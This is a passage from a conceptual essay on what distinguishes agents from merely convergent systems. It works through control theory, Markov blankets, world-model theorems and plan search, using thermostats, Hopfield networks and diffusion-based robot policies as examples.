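One could then describe the party planner as caring only about which invitations to send. Wentworth replies that this translation doesn't necessarily work in reverse, because almost any system can be described as optimizing its own actions, even if it isn't optimizing anything far away. He acknowledges that the essay does not show that some systems optimize at a distance and others don't.

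Distance also helps to settle what counts as an action. The hairs on a person's head constantly bump into air molecules, but we don't think of this as something the person does. Wentworth uses a result from *The Telephone Theorem* about information passing through many layers, such as the layers of air between a toaster and a distant measurement. In the limit of long distances, only information that deterministic constraints carry perfectly from layer to layer survives. Wentworth defines actions as the information that survives, which excludes the details of the hair's collisions. The exact boundary around the agent then matters less, since a driver looks much the same from far enough away whether or not we include the car.

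Another commenter objects that bacteria seem like agents, yet they follow chemicals that are already touching them. Wentworth replies that a bacterium is optimizing its own future state, which is far from its present decision. But this reasoning also applies to the systems he wants to exclude. A Hopfield network reaches its final state only after many updates, and a ball rolls for a while before it comes to rest. Wentworth says that optimization must also be robust to changes in the environment, a condition the essay leaves aside, but Hopfield networks and balls are fairly robust too.

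### The disturbance test

*Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) describes a more direct test from control theory, which is to disturb a quantity and see whether the system's output changes to cancel the disturbance. If it does, the quantity may be a controlled variable, meaning one that the system acts to hold near a set value.

For a thermostat, let d be the temperature the room would have without heating, o the number of degrees the heater adds, r the set temperature and q the actual temperature. Then

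q = o + d

o = G(r − q).

The gain G is how strongly the heater responds to a difference between the set temperature and the actual one. An ordinary thermostat only switches its heater on and off, so these equations describe either a heater with adjustable output or the average effect of the switching. Combining them gives

q = (Gr + d) / (1 + G).

Suppose G is 99 and the thermostat is set to 20 degrees. If the room would be at 10 degrees without heating, the heater adds 9.9 degrees and the room is at 19.9. If a cold night lowers the unheated temperature to 0, the heater adds 19.8 degrees and the room is at 19.8. A disturbance of 10 degrees changes the room's temperature by only 0.1 degree.

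Powers ran the test on people, who each moved a control stick to keep a bar of light level with the centre of a screen while a computer pushed the bar up and down at random. They could not see the disturbance itself, because the bar's position was the sum of the disturbance and the stick's position. Practised subjects kept the bar within about 2 percent of the full scale, and their hand movements were nearly a mirror image of the disturbance. Powers estimated their gain at 30 or more, which means they cancelled at least 97 percent of the disturbance.

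In another experiment, four bars moved independently, and the stick affected all of them at once. Powers asked each person to pick one bar and hold it steady. To find out which one, he calculated how much each bar would vary if the stick's movements were unrelated to the disturbances, and compared this with how much it actually varied. The chosen bar varied far less than expected, while over long runs the others varied about as much as expected.

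Powers also required that the system sense the quantity it controls. Covering the chosen bar with a strip of cardboard ended control of it, but covering the other bars had no effect.

Without this requirement, a ball in a valley could pass the test. If a steady force d pushes the ball sideways in Sommerer's valley, the slope pushes back with a force of 2x, and the ball comes to rest at x = d/2. A steeper valley would reduce the shift, much as a higher gain does for the thermostat. But we can wrap a thermostat's thermometer in insulation and leave the heater working. The ball has no such sensor, and we can't stop the slope from responding to the ball's position while leaving the slope in place.

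Hopfield networks and image samplers do not control anything outside themselves. If someone dims the monitor, the sampler doesn't make a brighter picture to compensate. The robot controls the ball's position, because if someone carries the ball up the hill, the robot will bring it back down, as long as it can see where the ball is. The thermostat also controls something outside itself, the temperature of the room. Anyone who denies that a thermostat is an agent, as López-Díaz and Gershenson do, must conclude that steering the outside world is not enough for agency.

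Powers argues that control systems control their inputs rather than their outputs. Strictly speaking, then, a thermostat controls the reading on its thermometer, not the temperature of the room. If someone puts a candle beneath the thermometer, the reading can stay near 20 degrees while the room gets cold. A control system steers the outside world only to the extent that its input depends on the outside world. Designers make control systems useful by making the input depend on what users care about and protecting it from everything else.

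### Goals inside a body or a simulation

Some agents pursue goals that don't concern the outside world. For example, a person may sit still and breathe slowly to calm a racing heart. If we draw the boundary at the skin, this person is not steering anything outside it. When asked about an agent that cares only about things very close to itself, Wentworth replied that he would probably not care about such an agent. That explains why he leaves such agents out of his work, but it doesn't show that they are not agents.

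A better reply is to move the boundary. If the agent is the nervous system, then the heart is outside it, so it is steering something outside itself. Whether a thermostat does so also depends on the boundary. The air in the room is outside if we draw the boundary around the thermostat and heater, but if we draw it around the whole house, the house is only regulating itself.

If we treat neuron 1 of the four-neuron Hopfield network as the outside world, the other three neurons still do not control it in Powers's sense. If someone flips neuron 1, it flips back, but the other three keep their values and give it the same input of 3 before and after the flip. Neuron 1 would return even if we cut the connections that carry its value to them, because they would keep the same values.

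It is harder to decide whether a system steers the world outside itself when that world is simulated. Skalse counts reinforcement learning programs as steering only the environment they run in, which may be a game. In *When is an action caused from within?*, Juel, Comolatti and colleagues (2019) studied simulated creatures that move left or right along the bottom of a grid to catch some falling blocks and avoid others. Each creature's brain has at most eight parts, each either on or off. The creature, the blocks and the grid are all numbers in one computer, so nothing outside the computer moves towards a target, although it is natural to say that the creature acts on its world.

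If we accept a boundary inside the computer, we also have to consider Flint's square-root program, which recovers when someone overwrites its estimate. We can treat the rule that updates the estimate as the system and the estimate as its world. If the rule kept reading an old copy of the estimate, it would stop correcting such changes. The program therefore passes the disturbance test, so if we accept such a boundary to include the simulated creatures, we have to include this program too.

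### When the samples are a robot's movements

A diffusion sampler can also steer the physical world if its samples are movements instead of pictures. In *Diffusion Policy*, Chi, Xu and colleagues (2023) trained samplers on recordings of people operating robots. Each sample is a short sequence of robot movements. The sampler takes recent camera images as an extra input, so the movements depend on what is in front of the robot. The robot carries out part of the sequence and takes new images, which the sampler uses to generate the next sequence. Generating a sequence takes about a tenth of a second with ten denoising steps.

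In one task, a real robot had to push a T-shaped block onto a target and then move its arm out of the way. It was trained on 136 human demonstrations. The robot succeeded in 95 percent of trials, counting a trial as a success if the block overlapped the target at least about as well as in the worst demonstration. Its average overlap was 0.80, compared with 0.84 for the human operators. The best versions of two older methods succeeded in 0 and 20 percent of trials.

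Simulated tasks gave more varied results. When the robot had to hang up a tool and received the exact positions of the objects, the better of two types of network averaged 87 percent success, compared with 31 percent for the best older method. When it had to push two blocks into two squares, one type of network placed both blocks in 94 percent of trials, the other in 11 percent, and the best older method in 71 percent.

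Chi and colleagues work out a simple case in which the connection with control is exact. Let s be how far something is from where it should be, and suppose the demonstrator always responds with the action a = −Ks, where K is a fixed number (or a matrix, if s has several parts). The best possible denoiser then points from any noisy action towards −Ks, and a deterministic sampler converges on that action. The thermostat follows the same rule, with G in place of K and the difference measured in the opposite direction. A sampler that learned from a heater with a gain of 99 would settle on an output of 9.9 at 0.1 degree below the set temperature.

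Two kinds of convergence therefore happen at once. Noise converges on a movement inside the computer in a fraction of a second, while the block on the table converges on its target in about 23 seconds. An image sampler has only the first kind of convergence.

How well the robot handles disturbances depends on how often it observes its surroundings. Chi and colleagues found that carrying out eight steps between observations worked best for most of the tasks they tested. With fewer, the movements were less consistent, and with many more, the robot reacted too slowly. If it generated the whole movement at the start and never looked again, it could not correct for someone moving the block, so it would fail the disturbance test even though the denoising was the same. The sampler therefore steers the world only as part of a system with a camera, an arm and regular observations. Researchers are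 still working on policies of this kind, and *Behavior Uncloning* retrained some in 2026.

### Attempts to fix the boundary

Since the verdict depends so much on the boundary, a rule for drawing it would help. The wiki page *Optimizer* suggests comparing two states of the world that differ only in one region. If only one of them leads to the target, that is good evidence that the region is responsible. When there is a wall in the valley, erasing the robot's program leaves the ball stuck behind the wall, so the rule correctly picks out the robot. But in a valley without a robot, flattening the slope also stops the ball from reaching the bottom, so the rule picks out the slope.

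The page also allows for cases where changing any one part leaves the optimization intact, but changing several together ends it. Filan's game of Go is such a case if his opponent is weak. His side will still win if we remove either Filan or Shin, but not if we remove both.

Barandiaran, Ezequiel Di Paolo and Marieke Rohde proposed that an agent's relationship with its environment is asymmetric. Every system affects its surroundings and is affected by them, but an agent also regulates how the two interact. For example, the wind moves both a leaf and a gliding bird, but the bird can tilt its wings to change how the wind acts on it. A ball doesn't regulate its interaction with the slope beneath it. The thermostat is a less clear case, because it regulates how much heat enters the room. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde also require an agent to maintain itself as a distinct individual and to act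 according to its own norms, which would exclude the thermostat.

Juel and colleagues measured how far a creature's actions result from its internal parts and how far from its sensors. They compared creatures that had evolved with one sensor to those that had evolved with two. The creatures with one sensor had to combine information from several moments to tell the blocks apart, and internal parts accounted for a larger share of the direct causes of their movements. In a simple thermostat, that share would be low, because the thermometer determines almost everything the thermostat does.

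Another approach uses Markov blankets. In statistics, a set of variables B is a Markov blanket between an inside and an outside if they are independent once we know B:

p(inside, outside | B) = p(inside | B) · p(outside | B).

The free energy principle, developed mainly by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, uses such blankets to define the boundaries of things. It divides a blanket into sensory states, through which the outside affects the inside, and active states, through which the inside affects the outside. In a thermostat, the thermometer reading would be a sensory state and the heater's output an active one.

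Critics object that stones and pendulums have Markov blankets too. Heat reaches the middle of a stone only through its outer layers, and two pendulums hanging from the same beam affect each other only through the beam. A blanket also doesn't have to be unique. In the toaster example from *The Telephone Theorem*, each layer of air between the toaster and the measurement is a Markov blanket, so many boundaries satisfy the mathematical definition equally well.

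Friston and colleagues responded by distinguishing several kinds of "particle", their term for anything with a Markov blanket. Inert particles, which presumably include stones, have no active states. Among particles with active states, "strange" particles are the closest to agents. Their active states do not directly affect their internal states, but do so only through their sensory states. This category is much narrower than everything with a blanket, but a simple thermostat still seems to belong to it, because the heater affects the thermostat's circuit only by changing the thermometer reading.

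## Whether it has a model of the world

Perhaps agents differ from thermostats and attractor networks in having a model of the world. A thermostat keeps a room warm, but it can't predict how hot the room would get if the heater stayed on all night. The person who sets the thermostat can, and so can a robot with a simulation of the room. To test this idea, we need to know what counts as a model, because people use the word for things as different as a thermometer reading and a physics simulator.

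### Three things called a model

Even the term "world model" has no settled meaning. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) notes that people apply it to programs that predict how a system changes, to video generators and to learned simulators. Some would even say that a rule for choosing actions contains a model implicitly. Three meanings matter for comparing agents with convergent systems:

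- A state that correlates with the surroundings. A thermometer reading rises and falls with the temperature, so anyone who sees the reading can tell how warm the room is.
- A learned distribution over data. An energy-based model of photographs, for example, treats a picture of a dog as more probable than random dots.
- A predictor of what each action would bring about. For every state s and action a, it gives the probability P(s′ | s, a) that the next state will be s′.

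The third is more than the second applied to sequences of events. A program that learned from films of busy streets might find that people open umbrellas shortly before heavy rain, and it would rightly predict rain when it saw umbrellas opening. But anyone who used it to choose actions would wrongly conclude that opening an umbrella could bring rain.

| System | State that tracks its surroundings | Learned distribution over data | Predictor of what actions would bring about |
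|---|---|---|---|
| Ball in a valley | Barely: once at rest, it marks the lowest point | No | No |
| Hopfield network | Only through the damaged pattern it starts from | Yes, in its couplings | No |
| Image sampler | Only through its prompt, if it has one | Yes, in its weights | No |
| Thermostat | Yes, the thermometer reading | No | No |
| Robot with a goal | Yes, the position of the object | Possibly | Depends on its program |

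Hopfield networks and image samplers predict missing or damaged parts of a pattern from the rest, but they take no actions whose results they could predict. The program of a robot that pushes a ball might include a simulation of how the ball rolls when pushed, or it might consist only of rules such as "if the ball is to the left, move left". Researchers in reinforcement learning usually use "world model" to mean a model that predicts the results of actions, as this simulation does.

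### The good regulator theorem

The title of a 1970 paper by the cyberneticians Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby claims that "every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system", but the theorem in the paper is weaker. If the title were true in any strong sense, every working thermostat would have a model of its room, and having a model could not separate thermostats from agents.

The theorem concerns a regulator that measures the state of a system and responds to it. The state and the response together determine an outcome. A regulator is optimal if it makes the outcome as predictable as possible, which means minimizing the entropy H = −Σ p(z) log₂ p(z), where p(z) is the probability of outcome z. Suppose cold and mild days are equally common. A room reaches 20 degrees if the heater is on during a cold day or off during a mild one. It reaches 5 degrees if the heater is off on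 a cold day, and 35 if the heater is on during a mild one. A regulator that heats only on cold days always produces 20 degrees, so the entropy is zero. If it switched the heater on at random half the time, the entropy would be 1.5 bits.

In the version of the theorem given in *Verifying Good Regulator Conditions for Hypergraph Observers* (2026), the simplest optimal regulator must be a homomorphic image of the system, which means that each state of the system leads to exactly one response. If the same state sometimes led to one outcome and sometimes to another, the regulator could lower the entropy by always producing whichever was more common overall. An optimal regulator therefore gets a single outcome from each state. It may still choose at random between responses that lead to the same outcome, but the simplest one doesn't.

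The theorem doesn't cover good regulators that are more complex than they need to be, as Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) point out in *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*. A more serious objection, from Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) in *General agents contain world models*, is that what the theorem counts as a model is only a fixed rule for responding to states, and that the rule may give the same response to all of them. For example, if a room is so well insulated that a heater on its lowest setting always keeps it at 20 degrees, the simplest optimal regulator never touches the heater. The theorem counts this regulator as a model of the weather, although nothing about it depends on the weather.

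### The internal model principle

The internal model principle of control theory, which Bruce Francis and Murray Wonham formalized in 1976, comes closer to the slogan. It concerns linear control systems that completely cancel a certain kind of disturbance, even if the details of the system change slightly. The controller in such a system must contain a copy of the process that generates the disturbance.

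The thermostat with a gain of 99, set to 20 degrees, left a small error. We can remove this error by having the controller adjust its previous output o at each step:

o ← o + k(r − q),

where r and q are the set and actual temperatures, as before, and k is a number between 0 and 2. The output stops changing only when q equals r. If the unheated room would be at 10 degrees, the heater settles at adding exactly 10, and if a cold night lowers the unheated temperature to 0, it settles at 20. The controller can now hold a steady output with no error to drive it, just as the weather can hold steady by itself. This is the copy that the principle requires. Once the controller has settled, anyone who reads its output can also work out the unheated temperature, which is r − o.

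Harder disturbances require more elaborate copies. If the unheated temperature falls by one degree per step and k is 0.5, this controller leaves the room 2 degrees too cold. To remove that error, it needs a second component that tracks how fast the unheated temperature is falling. It needs an internal oscillator with a 24-hour period to cancel a regular daily cycle.

Some regulators must contain a model of how the disturbance behaves, but this model doesn't compare the effects of different actions. An ordinary thermostat doesn't need even this model, because it doesn't matter if the room is a tenth of a degree too cold.

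### Beliefs in a thermostat

Virgo and colleagues prove a theorem that does cover every good regulator, using a different idea of a model. They describe an agent and its environment as two machines that take turns. The agent's state determines its action, and the environment changes in response and sends back a sensor reading, which changes the agent's state. An observer picks a "good set" of combined states, such as all those in which the room is between 19 and 25 degrees. The agent is a good regulator if some non-empty set R of combined states lies inside the good set and the system never leaves R once in it.

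The observer can then interpret each state x of the agent as a belief that the environment is in one of the states that R pairs with x:

ψ(x) = {y : (x, y) is in R}.

The main step in the proof is to show that these beliefs always update consistently. After any action and sensor reading, the new belief includes every environment state that a careful reasoner with the old belief could not rule out.

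A simple thermostat illustrates this. Suppose a room warms by one degree per step when the heater is on and cools by one when it is off. The thermostat turns the heater off at 22 degrees and on at 20, and leaves it unchanged at 21. If it starts with the heater on at 20, the system cycles through four combined states: on at 20, on at 21, off at 22 and off at 21. An observer can interpret "on" as the belief that the room is at 20 or 21 degrees, and "off" as the belief that it is at 21 or 22. When the heater is on, the room must be at 21 or 22 on the next step. If the thermometer then reads 22, the thermostat switches to "off". The belief that the room is at 21 or 22 is true but less precise than the reading, because the thermostat has only two states in which to store information. The theorem allows this kind of forgetting.

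Because the theorem of Virgo and colleagues covers every regulator, some of the models are trivial. Their example is a doorstop, which has only one state and so only one belief, which never changes. The ball in the valley also counts as a regulator if we follow it in small time steps and pick "near the bottom" as the good set. Its surroundings never change, so the only belief an observer can give it is that the valley is the way it is. A detective is at the other extreme, with beliefs that change with every clue. Virgo and colleagues think the difference lies in how closely a system is intertwined with its environment, but they don't yet have a measure of this. Without one, their theorem cannot separate agents from attractors, since every system that stays where an observer wants it has a model.

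### Working out a model from an agent's choices

Jonathan Richens and Tom Everitt set a stricter standard, under which a model has to match how the environment works. In *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), they proved that any agent that can keep doing well at a decision task when parts of the environment start to work differently must have learned a causal model of the process that generates its data.

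Suppose an agent uses a barometer to decide whether to hang out the washing, because a low reading normally means rain. If someone jams the needle at its lowest reading and tells the agent, the agent has to realize that the jam doesn't affect the weather. To cope with many such changes, it must know that air pressure affects both the needle and the rain, and that the needle affects neither the pressure nor the rain. The online post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* extends this reasoning to everything upstream of an outcome. To control the outcome, an agent must know what directly influences it, what influences those things, and so on. This connection between competence across many environments and having a model would make Kosoy's learning requirement more specific.

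The 2025 paper by Richens and colleagues varies the agent's goals instead of its environment. It assumes that the environment has finitely many states, that its rules never change and that the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state, has at least two actions and never chooses at random. Each goal is a sequence of steps, such as "eventually reach s and take action a, then be in s′ at the next moment", or a choice between several such sequences. The depth n of a goal is the number of steps in its longest sequence. An agent has a failure rate of at most δ if its chance of achieving each goal of depth n or less is at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance for that goal.

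Under these assumptions, the agent's choices determine an estimate P̂ of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ).

The proof gives a method for extracting the estimate. Suppose pulling a lever opens a gate with probability 0.7, and we ask an agent to pull it ten times. The agent succeeds if it first raises a red flag and the gate then opens at most k times, or if it first raises a blue flag and the gate then opens more than k times. The colour of the flag shows which result the agent is betting on.

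| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | More than k |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | More than k |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | At most k |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | At most k |

As we increase k from 0, a perfect agent raises the blue flag until k reaches 7, when it switches to red. With ten pulls, a perfect agent switches at 7 only if the gate's probability of opening is between about 0.65 and 0.74, so we could estimate this probability from the flags without seeing the gate. An agent with a failure rate of 0.2 has to switch at the same point, but one with a failure rate of 0.4 may bet wrongly at k = 7 and not switch until 8. Repeating the procedure for every state, action and possible next state gives a complete model of the environment.

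Ten pulls correspond to a depth of 21, since each pull adds two steps and the flag adds one. For a perfect agent, the formula limits the error to 0.145. With 1,000 pulls, the limit is 0.0145 for a perfect agent and 0.046 for an agent with a tenth of the best possible chance of success. An agent can still miss rare events. If the gate opened once in a thousand pulls, an agent with ten pulls would make the same bets as if the gate never opened.

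Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of the method on agents in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At every goal depth they tested, the agents failed completely on some goals, which violates the theorem's assumptions. The recovered probabilities still had a low average error, which fell roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the depth of the goals that the agents handled well.

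### Why one target is not enough

The result depends on long goals. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is optimal only for goals it must achieve on the very next step, we can't infer the size of any transition probability from its choices. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best. If a lever and a button both open the gate, it would always choose the lever whether the lever works 90 percent of the time and the button 80 percent, or the lever works 2 percent of the time and the button 1 percent.

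A thermostat is similar. We can set it to many different temperatures, but every setting relies only on the fact that heating warms the room. The ability to take on new goals therefore implies a model only if the goals are varied and long enough and the agent is good at achieving them.

The theorem does not apply to a system with one fixed target, because we cannot give it other goals to choose between. Examples are the ball, the Hopfield network, an image sampler without prompts, and a robot that can only carry balls to the bottom of a valley. The robot may contain a detailed simulation of the valley or none, and we may not be able to tell which from its behaviour.

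Even when the theorem applies, it does not show that the agent uses a model. The agent could have an enormous table that lists the right first move for every goal. The table would contain a model in the theorem's sense, because we could extract the probabilities from it, but the agent would only be looking up answers. Richens and colleagues acknowledge that they prove only that the policy encodes a model, not that the agent plans with it.

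### Extensions and objections from 2026

Later work has relaxed several of the assumptions. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that sometimes choose at random, if their failure rate is below one half. The limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin to choose between the two flags would always have at least half the best possible chance of success, but we could learn nothing from its choices.

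Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough. We could ask the agent to bet on the gate either opening r times in a row or staying shut s times in a row. At a probability of 0.7, three openings in a row (34 percent) are more likely than staying shut once (30 percent), but four in a row (24 percent) are less likely. These two choices alone put the probability between about 0.68 and 0.72.

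His third extension covers agents that cannot see the full state of the environment, even if every state looks the same to them. The result still holds because the goals have no deadline, so an agent that wanders at random will eventually pull the lever the required number of times. The only decision that requires thought is the first bet. Cifuentes admits that the result fails if the goals concern what the agent observes instead of the true state, and that it might fail if delay were penalized. His explanation also makes the original theorem less surprising. The goals are very close to questions about the probability, so naturally an agent must know the answers to do well at them.

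Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, assumes only that the agent does well on average over a set of bets. For a single bet, the proportion of the best possible chance that the agent loses is

δ = w |u₁ − u₂| / max(u₁, u₂),

where u₁ and u₂ are the chances of success for the two options and w is the probability that the agent picks the worse one. For the gate at k = 8, an agent that loses 5 percent of the best possible chance can pick the wrong flag at most 6 percent of the time. At k = 7, where the odds are closer, the same loss allows it to be wrong 13 percent of the time.

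Nayebi argues that when an agent cannot see everything, its doing well does not reveal the true transition probabilities without further assumptions. This seems to conflict with Cifuentes, but Nayebi's bets concern observations, and Cifuentes also concedes that the result fails for those. According to Nayebi, good performance does require memory. If two corridors look identical but the lever works in only one of them, an agent that bets well must remember enough of its past to know which corridor it is in.

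He also proves that even a perfect set of transition probabilities leaves some questions unanswered. For example, an agent might know that the lever and the button each open the gate half the time, but still be unable to tell whether the button would have worked on an occasion when the lever failed.

*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) questions whether any real agent meets the original assumptions for all goals. It proves that, for any failure rate below 1, an imperfect agent without memory or randomness will exceed that rate on some sufficiently long goal. This does not contradict the 2025 theorem, which sets a maximum depth and needs only a small number of goals for its proof. But it suggests we should expect agents to model some parts of their environment accurately and others poorly. For example, an agent that shops online must know what the checkout button does, but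 it can be completely wrong about pages it never visits.

Lu and colleagues therefore test one transition at a time. One part of their error bound shrinks as the goals get longer, but the other stays fixed, at about 0.026 for a transition probability of 0.7 and a failure rate of 0.1. Their algorithm takes the true probability as an input and checks whether the agent's choices are consistent with it, so it is useful for certifying an agent in a familiar environment but cannot discover how an unfamiliar one works.

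### Models that pursue nothing

Even if broad competence requires a model, a system with a model need not be an agent, as video generators show. Given a picture of a ball on a slope, a good generator can produce a film of the ball rolling down. It may be a model only in the second sense, a distribution over films. But *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* describes how recent work has blurred the boundaries between predicting the world, simulating interactions with it and generating actions. If a generator also accepts commands such as "push the ball left" and correctly shows the results, it is a model in the third sense as well.

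Such a generator still doesn't try to get the ball anywhere. Depending on the command, it will show the ball reaching the bottom or rolling off a cliff, and it does nothing to make either more likely. If it works by diffusion, its sampling converges on a plausible film, but not on any particular state of the ball in the film. Accurate prediction isn't a goal it pursues either, because training made its predictions more accurate, and the finished generator doesn't interfere with the world to make them come true.

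Even a Hopfield network could have a small model of this kind. Suppose that in each stored pattern, some neurons represent a situation, others an action and the rest the result. If we hold the first two groups fixed and let the others settle, the network recalls what that action leads to in that situation. It can now predict consequences, but it is no more an agent than before. Richens and colleagues mention AI safety proposals that depend on this separation and would build passive oracles, which are essentially world models, to avoid the dangers of agents. Turning a video generator or an oracle into an agent would require adding something that uses its predictions to choose actions.

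### Agents that do without a model

Some systems pursue things without an apparent model of the world. The neuroscientist Valentino Braitenberg imagined small vehicles with two light sensors and two wheels, each sensor driving the wheel on the opposite side. A lamp on the left makes the right wheel turn faster, so the vehicle turns left, towards it. If someone moves the lamp, the vehicle follows. Its sensor readings correlate with the position of the lamp, but nothing in it predicts what would happen if it turned the other way. Virgo and colleagues note that research on artificial life has produced many such systems.

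It is debatable whether Braitenberg's vehicles are agents, but bacteria are a stronger case because Biehl and many others count them as agents. A swimming bacterium compares the concentration of food now with the concentration a moment ago, and it changes direction less often when the concentration is rising. This brief record of its surroundings is a model only in the first sense. The bacterium has a model in any other sense only if we count the assumption built into its behaviour, that food usually lies in the direction in which the concentration rises. By that standard a thermostat has a model too, because the assumption that heating warms the room is built into its wiring.

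Robots raise the same problem. The diffusion policy that pushed a T-shaped block learned to imitate human movements, and its training did not require it to predict where the block would go. It may have learned to predict this anyway, but the theorem of Richens and colleagues cannot settle whether it did, because the robot had only one task. It would be strange to have to search the policy's weights for a world model before judging whether the robot was pursuing a goal.

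The roboticist Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that intelligent behaviour can emerge from direct interaction with the world, which he considered its own best model. Richens and colleagues present their theorem as a reason to doubt that this approach could produce general agents that don't learn a model. Both views can be correct, because a machine that is good at one task may be able to observe what happens next instead of predicting it, while one that has to choose well between many long and unfamiliar tasks needs to predict the results of its actions before it takes them.

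## Whether it searches over plans

A system can have an accurate model of the world without using it to decide what to do. One way to use a model is plan search, which means comparing possible courses of action by their predicted results before acting. A robot with a goal might do this, but a ball in a valley doesn't, so plan search is another candidate for what agents have and merely convergent systems lack.

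### Romeo and the iron filings

In *The Principles of Psychology* (James, 1918), first published in 1890, William James compares Romeo with iron filings. A magnet pulls the filings straight towards it, and if a card covers its poles, they press against the card forever. Romeo also moves straight towards Juliet when nothing is in the way, but if a wall separates them, he soon climbs over it or finds another way round. Romeo can keep changing his path to reach a fixed end, whereas the filings follow a fixed path and reach the magnet only if nothing happens to block it. James concludes that pursuing future ends and choosing means to reach them are the mark of a mind.

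His other example is a frog at the bottom of a pail of water, under an upside-down jar. Air bubbles would rise into the jar and stay there, but the frog explores until it finds the rim and swims out. The frog passes James's test, but it may never have compared routes, since it could have kept trying directions until one worked. James also reports that when a headless frog loses the foot it would normally use to wipe acid off its knee, it often uses the other one. Some physiologists saw this as evidence of intelligence in the spinal cord, but a second reflex that starts when the irritation continues would have the same result. Varying the means is therefore weaker evidence of plan search than it seems, because a system can do it without searching over plans.

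### A wall on a grid

A robot on a grid of three columns and three rows can move up, down, left or right. It starts at (1,2), in the first column and second row, and its goal is (3,2). The square between them, (2,2), is blocked. If we ignore the obstacle, the robot is two moves from its goal. It can move only to (1,1) or (1,3), and both are three moves from the goal. A robot that moves only when that brings it closer to its goal would therefore stay where it is, like the filings behind the card.

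Breadth-first search finds a way round. It lists the squares the robot could reach in one move, then the new ones it could reach in two, and so on:

| Moves | New squares |
|---|---|
| 1 | (1,1) and (1,3) |
| 2 | (2,1) and (2,3) |
| 3 | (3,1) and (3,3) |
| 4 | (3,2), the goal |

The robot works back from the goal and finds a path such as (1,2), (1,1), (2,1), (3,1), (3,2). Its distance from the goal along this path is 2, 3, 2, 1 and 0. It makes the first move, which takes it further away, because it has already computed that the path reaches the goal.

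A robot could also get round the obstacle without searching. The eight free squares form a ring with the start and the goal on opposite sides, so a robot that moved at random would reach the goal in 16 moves on average. A robot that followed the rule "keep the obstacle on your left" would need only four, the same as with breadth-first search. We could tell the rule-following robot apart from one that searches by also blocking (2,1). The rule-following robot would still go down to (1,1), have to turn back, and reach the goal in six moves. A robot that knew about the new obstacle and searched would go round the other way in four.

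### Proposing, predicting, scoring and choosing

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Evan Hubinger and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimizer as a system that searches internally through a set of possibilities, such as outputs or plans, for ones that score highly on an objective function. The system must explicitly represent this function, which is a rule that gives each possibility a score.

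We can divide a search over plans into four parts: proposing plans, predicting what each would lead to, scoring the results and choosing a plan. On the grid, a robot could propose all 256 sequences of four moves, predict where each ends, and score it 1 if it ends at the goal and 0 otherwise. Only two sequences would score 1, and the robot could choose either.

This definition excludes the ball and the thermostat, neither of which considers alternatives. A Hopfield network is harder to classify. Each neuron takes whichever of its two values gives the lower energy, which could count as a very small search. But the network never calculates its energy, so it doesn't seem to represent its objective explicitly.

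But the same is true of some systems that most people would call optimizers. Flint's square-root program uses only the slope of its error, 4x(x² − 2), to improve its estimate, so it would give the same answer if we deleted every mention of the error itself, (x² − 2)². To count it as an optimizer, we would have to accept an objective that someone could work out by reading the code. Someone could also work out a Hopfield network's energy from its weights, so we would have to count the network as an optimizer too.

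### Settling as a form of search

The more serious difficulty is that a system can search by settling. Suppose we write 0 on the goal square of the grid and any numbers we like on the other free squares. At each step, we replace the number on every free square except the goal with one more than the smallest number on a free neighbouring square. The numbers settle at the true distances to the goal round the obstacle, with 1 on (3,1) and (3,3), 2 on (2,1) and (2,3), 3 on (1,1) and (1,3), and 4 on the start. A robot that always moves to a square with a smaller number now gets round the obstacle.

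These numbers meet Flint's definition of an optimizing system because they converge from any starting values, and if someone overwrites one of them, the rule corrects it. Updating them also produces the same result as breadth-first search. If we block (2,1), the number on (1,1) changes from 3 to 5, and the robot goes the other way. The same process can therefore both converge and search, so searching doesn't separate agents from convergent systems.

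John Hopfield and David Tank used a neural network in a similar way in *"Neural" Computation of Decisions in Optimization Problems* (1985), applying it to the travelling-salesman problem, which is to find the shortest round trip that visits every city once. For N cities, the network has N² neurons arranged in a table, with a row for each city and a column for each position in the tour. If the neuron in row B and column 3 is on, city B comes third. The energy includes a term for the length of the tour and penalties for putting a city in two positions, putting two cities in one position, or having the wrong number of neurons on. The penalties are all zero for a valid tour, so the valid tour with the lowest energy is the shortest one.

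With ten cities, the network had 100 neurons and there were 181,440 possible tours. In 20 runs, it found a valid tour 16 times, and about half the runs ended in one of the two shortest tours. G. V. Wilson and G. S. Pawley had trouble repeating this success, and reported in 1988 that only 15 percent of their runs produced a valid tour.

The penalties are hard to set. Suppose four cities lie at the corners of a square with sides of length 1. The shortest tour has length 4, but a trip that leaves out one city has length 3.41. If the penalty for leaving out a city is less than 0.59, the shorter trip will have lower energy than the full tour. But strong penalties can trap the network in a bad tour, because it must pass through invalid states to reach another valid tour by changing one neuron at a time. Hopfield and Tank reduced this problem by letting neurons take values between 0 and 1, so that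 an early state could be a mixture of many tours.

### Planning by denoising and by energy minimization

Diffusion samplers can also produce plans. *Planning with Diffusion for Flexible Behavior Synthesis* (Michael Janner, Yilun Du and colleagues, 2022) presents Diffuser, a system in which each sample is a table of a robot's states and actions at every moment of a plan. The sampler denoises the whole table at once. The user can set a destination by holding the first and last states fixed while the sampler fills in the rest. The sampler can also follow the slope of a predicted reward, much as an image sampler follows a classifier. Diffusion Policy, by contrast, imitates demonstrated movements without scoring their outcomes.

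In three standard mazes, Diffuser scored 114, 122 and 123, on a scale where a reference expert scores 100. A leading method that learned from the same recordings without planning scored 47, 35 and 59.

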